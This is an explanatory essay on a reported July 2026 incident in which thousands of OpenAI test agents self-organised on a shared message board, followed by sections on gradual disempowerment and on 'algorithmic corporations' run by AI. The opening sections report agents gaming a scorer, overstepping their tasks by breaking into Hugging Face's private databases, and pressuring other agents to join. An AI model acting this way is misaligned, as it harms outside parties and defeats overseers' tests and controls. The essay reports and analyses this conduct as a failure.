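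### The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026

In July 2026 a much larger group of agents organised itself without being asked. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each with its own task, and meant to keep them apart. But by mistake, perhaps 30 to 40 per cent of the targets had no permitted solution. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some discovered that they could leave each other messages in a system they all used.

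METR and a researcher from Redwood Research wrote the fullest outside account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents used the message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and got into some of its private databases.

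The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how an automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. They had already worked out how to produce the answers that the test asked for, but they concluded from a research paper about the test that the scorer would read the records of their work and reject any answer they had obtained by forbidden means. OpenAI had not set up such a check, so the agents spent days trying to fool a scorer that did not exist when they could have submitted their answers and passed. Pavlova and Tanaka think a few agents misread limited evidence and the error spread through the group.

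The agents developed many habits of a human organisation. The agent that started the message board passed its notes to a newcomer that had the same task and far more computing time left. The newcomer handed out hundreds of assignments, and other agents delegated parts of them further. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, 9 had received work from the newcomer, directly or through other agents. The agents also invented personal mailboxes, partly because the main board had become too long to read conveniently.

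The agents also had rules for shared property. In one team, only one agent was allowed to change a particular file. When the file disappeared and its owner did not respond, a teammate looked up what others had done in a similar case, announced a countdown, waited for objections and then restored the file. The owner later thanked it. In another case, an agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, heard nothing and went ahead.

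Some agents risked failing their own tasks to find out something useful to the others, or to "the collective", as some called it. Recruiters looked for agents with little computing time left and sometimes put heavy pressure on them. The agents' risk-taking was a mild version of the self-sacrifice that Shulman predicted, though no owner had selected for it. METR thinks the group achieved things that even a very long-running agent probably could not have done alone, though the group never found a general way to fool the scorer.

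OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to an internal-only research model running with reduced safeguards. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026) reports that OpenAI concluded that its alignment work had failed as much as its security had, and that the behaviour had first appeared more than two months earlier.

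METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which could remove confidential information from their report. They say they disclosed any removal that was important to their conclusions. A bigger weakness is that they had far too much material to read and left most of the analysis to AI agents, which made mistakes. The main events are well established, but the exact percentages are less certain.

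### Whether the group was a collective agent

The group on the message board seems to have been an agent by Christian List's test, which requires beliefs, goals and actions that fit them. The group acted on a shared but false belief about the scorer. It kept the same goal while changing its methods, and once the attack looked promising, hundreds of its members switched to it within hours.

On the other hand, the agents may have resembled List's villagers, whose individual aims explain why they cooperate. Most of the agents on the board wanted to pass a test, and a general way of cheating would have helped them all. This explains much of the cooperation, but it doesn't explain as well why some agents wrecked their own tasks. Those agents often gave up little, though, because recruiters preferred agents that were about to run out of time or thought they had already spoiled their chances. METR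 also noticed that the agents were generally willing to help each other, which may have been because OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate in some situations.

Another test is whether the behaviour continues after the leaders change. The work grew after the founder handed it over. Early on 12 July, the main coordinators of the attack stopped running, and the attack soon subsided. But a large share of the ordinary participants stopped at the same time, probably because something outside the group shut them down, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. We therefore cannot tell whether the group would have found new leaders and continued.

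The group was probably a loose collective agent for a few days, more like a political movement with organisers than a company with directors. Its unity matters less for judging the danger than how rarely its members refused. METR counted 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and over 90 per cent of them joined in. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their tasks, but thought it would help the others. At least one agent declined because it considered the activity malicious.

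People do not always do better, as the police battalion at Józefów showed. But they differ from each other, so someone who recruits hundreds of them for a crime is likely to approach one who will report it. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack were copies of one model, so an argument that persuaded one had a good chance of persuading nearly all.

### When institutions no longer need people

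The July group broke its makers' rules, but Kulveit and colleagues describe a danger that would remain even if no AI system ever did so. They argue that economies and governments serve people reasonably well for two reasons. The first is that people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The second is that these institutions need people to work, pay taxes and fight, so they have to keep people fairly healthy, educated and content. This dependence is easy to overlook because it has always existed.

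If AI does the work more cheaply, the second reason weakens. Suppose a government gets 80 per cent of its revenue from taxing people's work and spending. If half the population stops working and spending in protest, it loses 40 per cent of its revenue. If AI companies later pay 95 per cent of the taxes, the same protest costs it 2.5 per cent. The voters have the same rights as before, but the government loses much less revenue if it ignores them.

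People could lose influence to AI without anyone intending it, an outcome Kulveit and colleagues call gradual disempowerment. A company that insists on human oversight of every decision will be slower than a rival that does not, so it may lose customers until it drops the requirement or closes. Young people have less reason to train for jobs that AI may soon do, which makes employers depend on AI even more. Companies can also use their growing wealth to influence the laws and public opinion that might otherwise slow them down.

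In the milder version, people stay rich but no longer decide what the economy is for. In the more severe version, they cannot compete with AI systems for land and energy and struggle to meet basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues believe this loss of influence could be permanent, which would make it an existential catastrophe. They also say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing it.

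History only partly supports the main premise of Kulveit and colleagues. The East India Company needed Bengal's taxpayers and still let a great many of them starve, while most rich countries look after retired people who will never work again. Oil-rich states are a closer comparison, since a government with oil revenue depends less on its people's work. Several are dictatorships, but Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that people can keep control of a government that does not need them if they have firm control beforehand. But even Norway's government needs Norwegians to run its hospitals, police and army, whereas Kulveit and colleagues describe a world in which it would not.

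*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of gradual disempowerment for assuming that AI will keep progressing without interruption. A war, a shortage of chips or a political backlash could stop the process halfway. This is a fair criticism of any claim that disempowerment is inevitable. However, the argument only requires AI to become better value than people in most jobs, which could happen even after several interruptions and without an intelligence explosion.

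Another objection is that obedient AI systems could protect people's interests. A voter with an AI adviser as good as any company's could notice the process early and help organise against it. Kulveit and colleagues reply that making each AI obey its user or designer is not enough, because everyone would still compete under the same pressures. A shareholder's obedient AI might correctly advise investing in the company that employs nobody. To prevent this, people would need to agree on rules for everyone, as they do with pollution, while they still had enough power to enforce them.

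### Legal form for companies run by AI

Rules have to apply to someone, and with AI agents it can be hard to identify who. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a home assistant that starts 17 copies of itself to speed up your internet connection. The copies consult AI systems from other companies, and three months later the FBI arrives because your home has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can tell which agent decided to use the network.

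The paper argues that a court would want to know which person is behind an action, so that it can hold that person responsible. The court will also need to know which AI agent acted, and what belongs to that agent and what does not, because a careful owner often cannot predict or watch everything an agent does. Penalties could then discourage the agent itself, which would not need to be conscious, only to have goals that the penalty would obstruct.

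Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, which people would own and AI agents would run. It could hold property, sign contracts and be a party in court. Each of its official actions would carry a secure digital certificate, so anyone could trace the action to the company and then to its owners. The agents in charge would give the certificate only to agents they trusted, since the company could lose its money and the computing power it runs on if they chose badly. Arbel and colleagues expect that A-corps which chose badly would go bankrupt, and that the survivors would each pursue a fairly consistent set of goals.

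The July incident offers some support for the idea that agents would organise themselves this way. After one agent on the message board accidentally impersonated another, several began to sign important messages cryptographically so others could check who had sent them. They had a practical reason to make themselves identifiable, even though no law required it. However, at least one agent seems to have trusted a signature without checking it.

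Courts could order an A-corp to pay damages, and presumably dissolve it, as they can an ordinary company. But these penalties deter it only if it has enough to lose. Suppose an A-corp with $1 million can make another $3 million by fraud, with an even chance that a court will find out and take everything. Fraud leaves it with $2 million on average, twice what it would have by staying honest. For an A-corp with $10 million, the same fraud would leave only $6.5 million on average. To deter such fraud, a law could require A-corps to hold a minimum amount of money or insurance.

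The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki argues the opposite, that governments should ban businesses run by algorithms because they would be useful mainly for crime. He also fears that they would move to whichever country regulated them least. Arbel and colleagues answer that governments could refuse such companies access to American customers and to computing power. That would require governments to keep control over this access, and companies that own property and can operate without rest might gain enough influence to weaken that control. Arbel and colleagues accept that they have to answer this worry about gradual disempowerment.

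Dissolving an A-corp would also achieve less than dissolving a company run by people, because copies of its agents could carry on elsewhere. The agents that attacked Hugging Face owned nothing and had no legal form, and they got the computers they needed by breaking into them.
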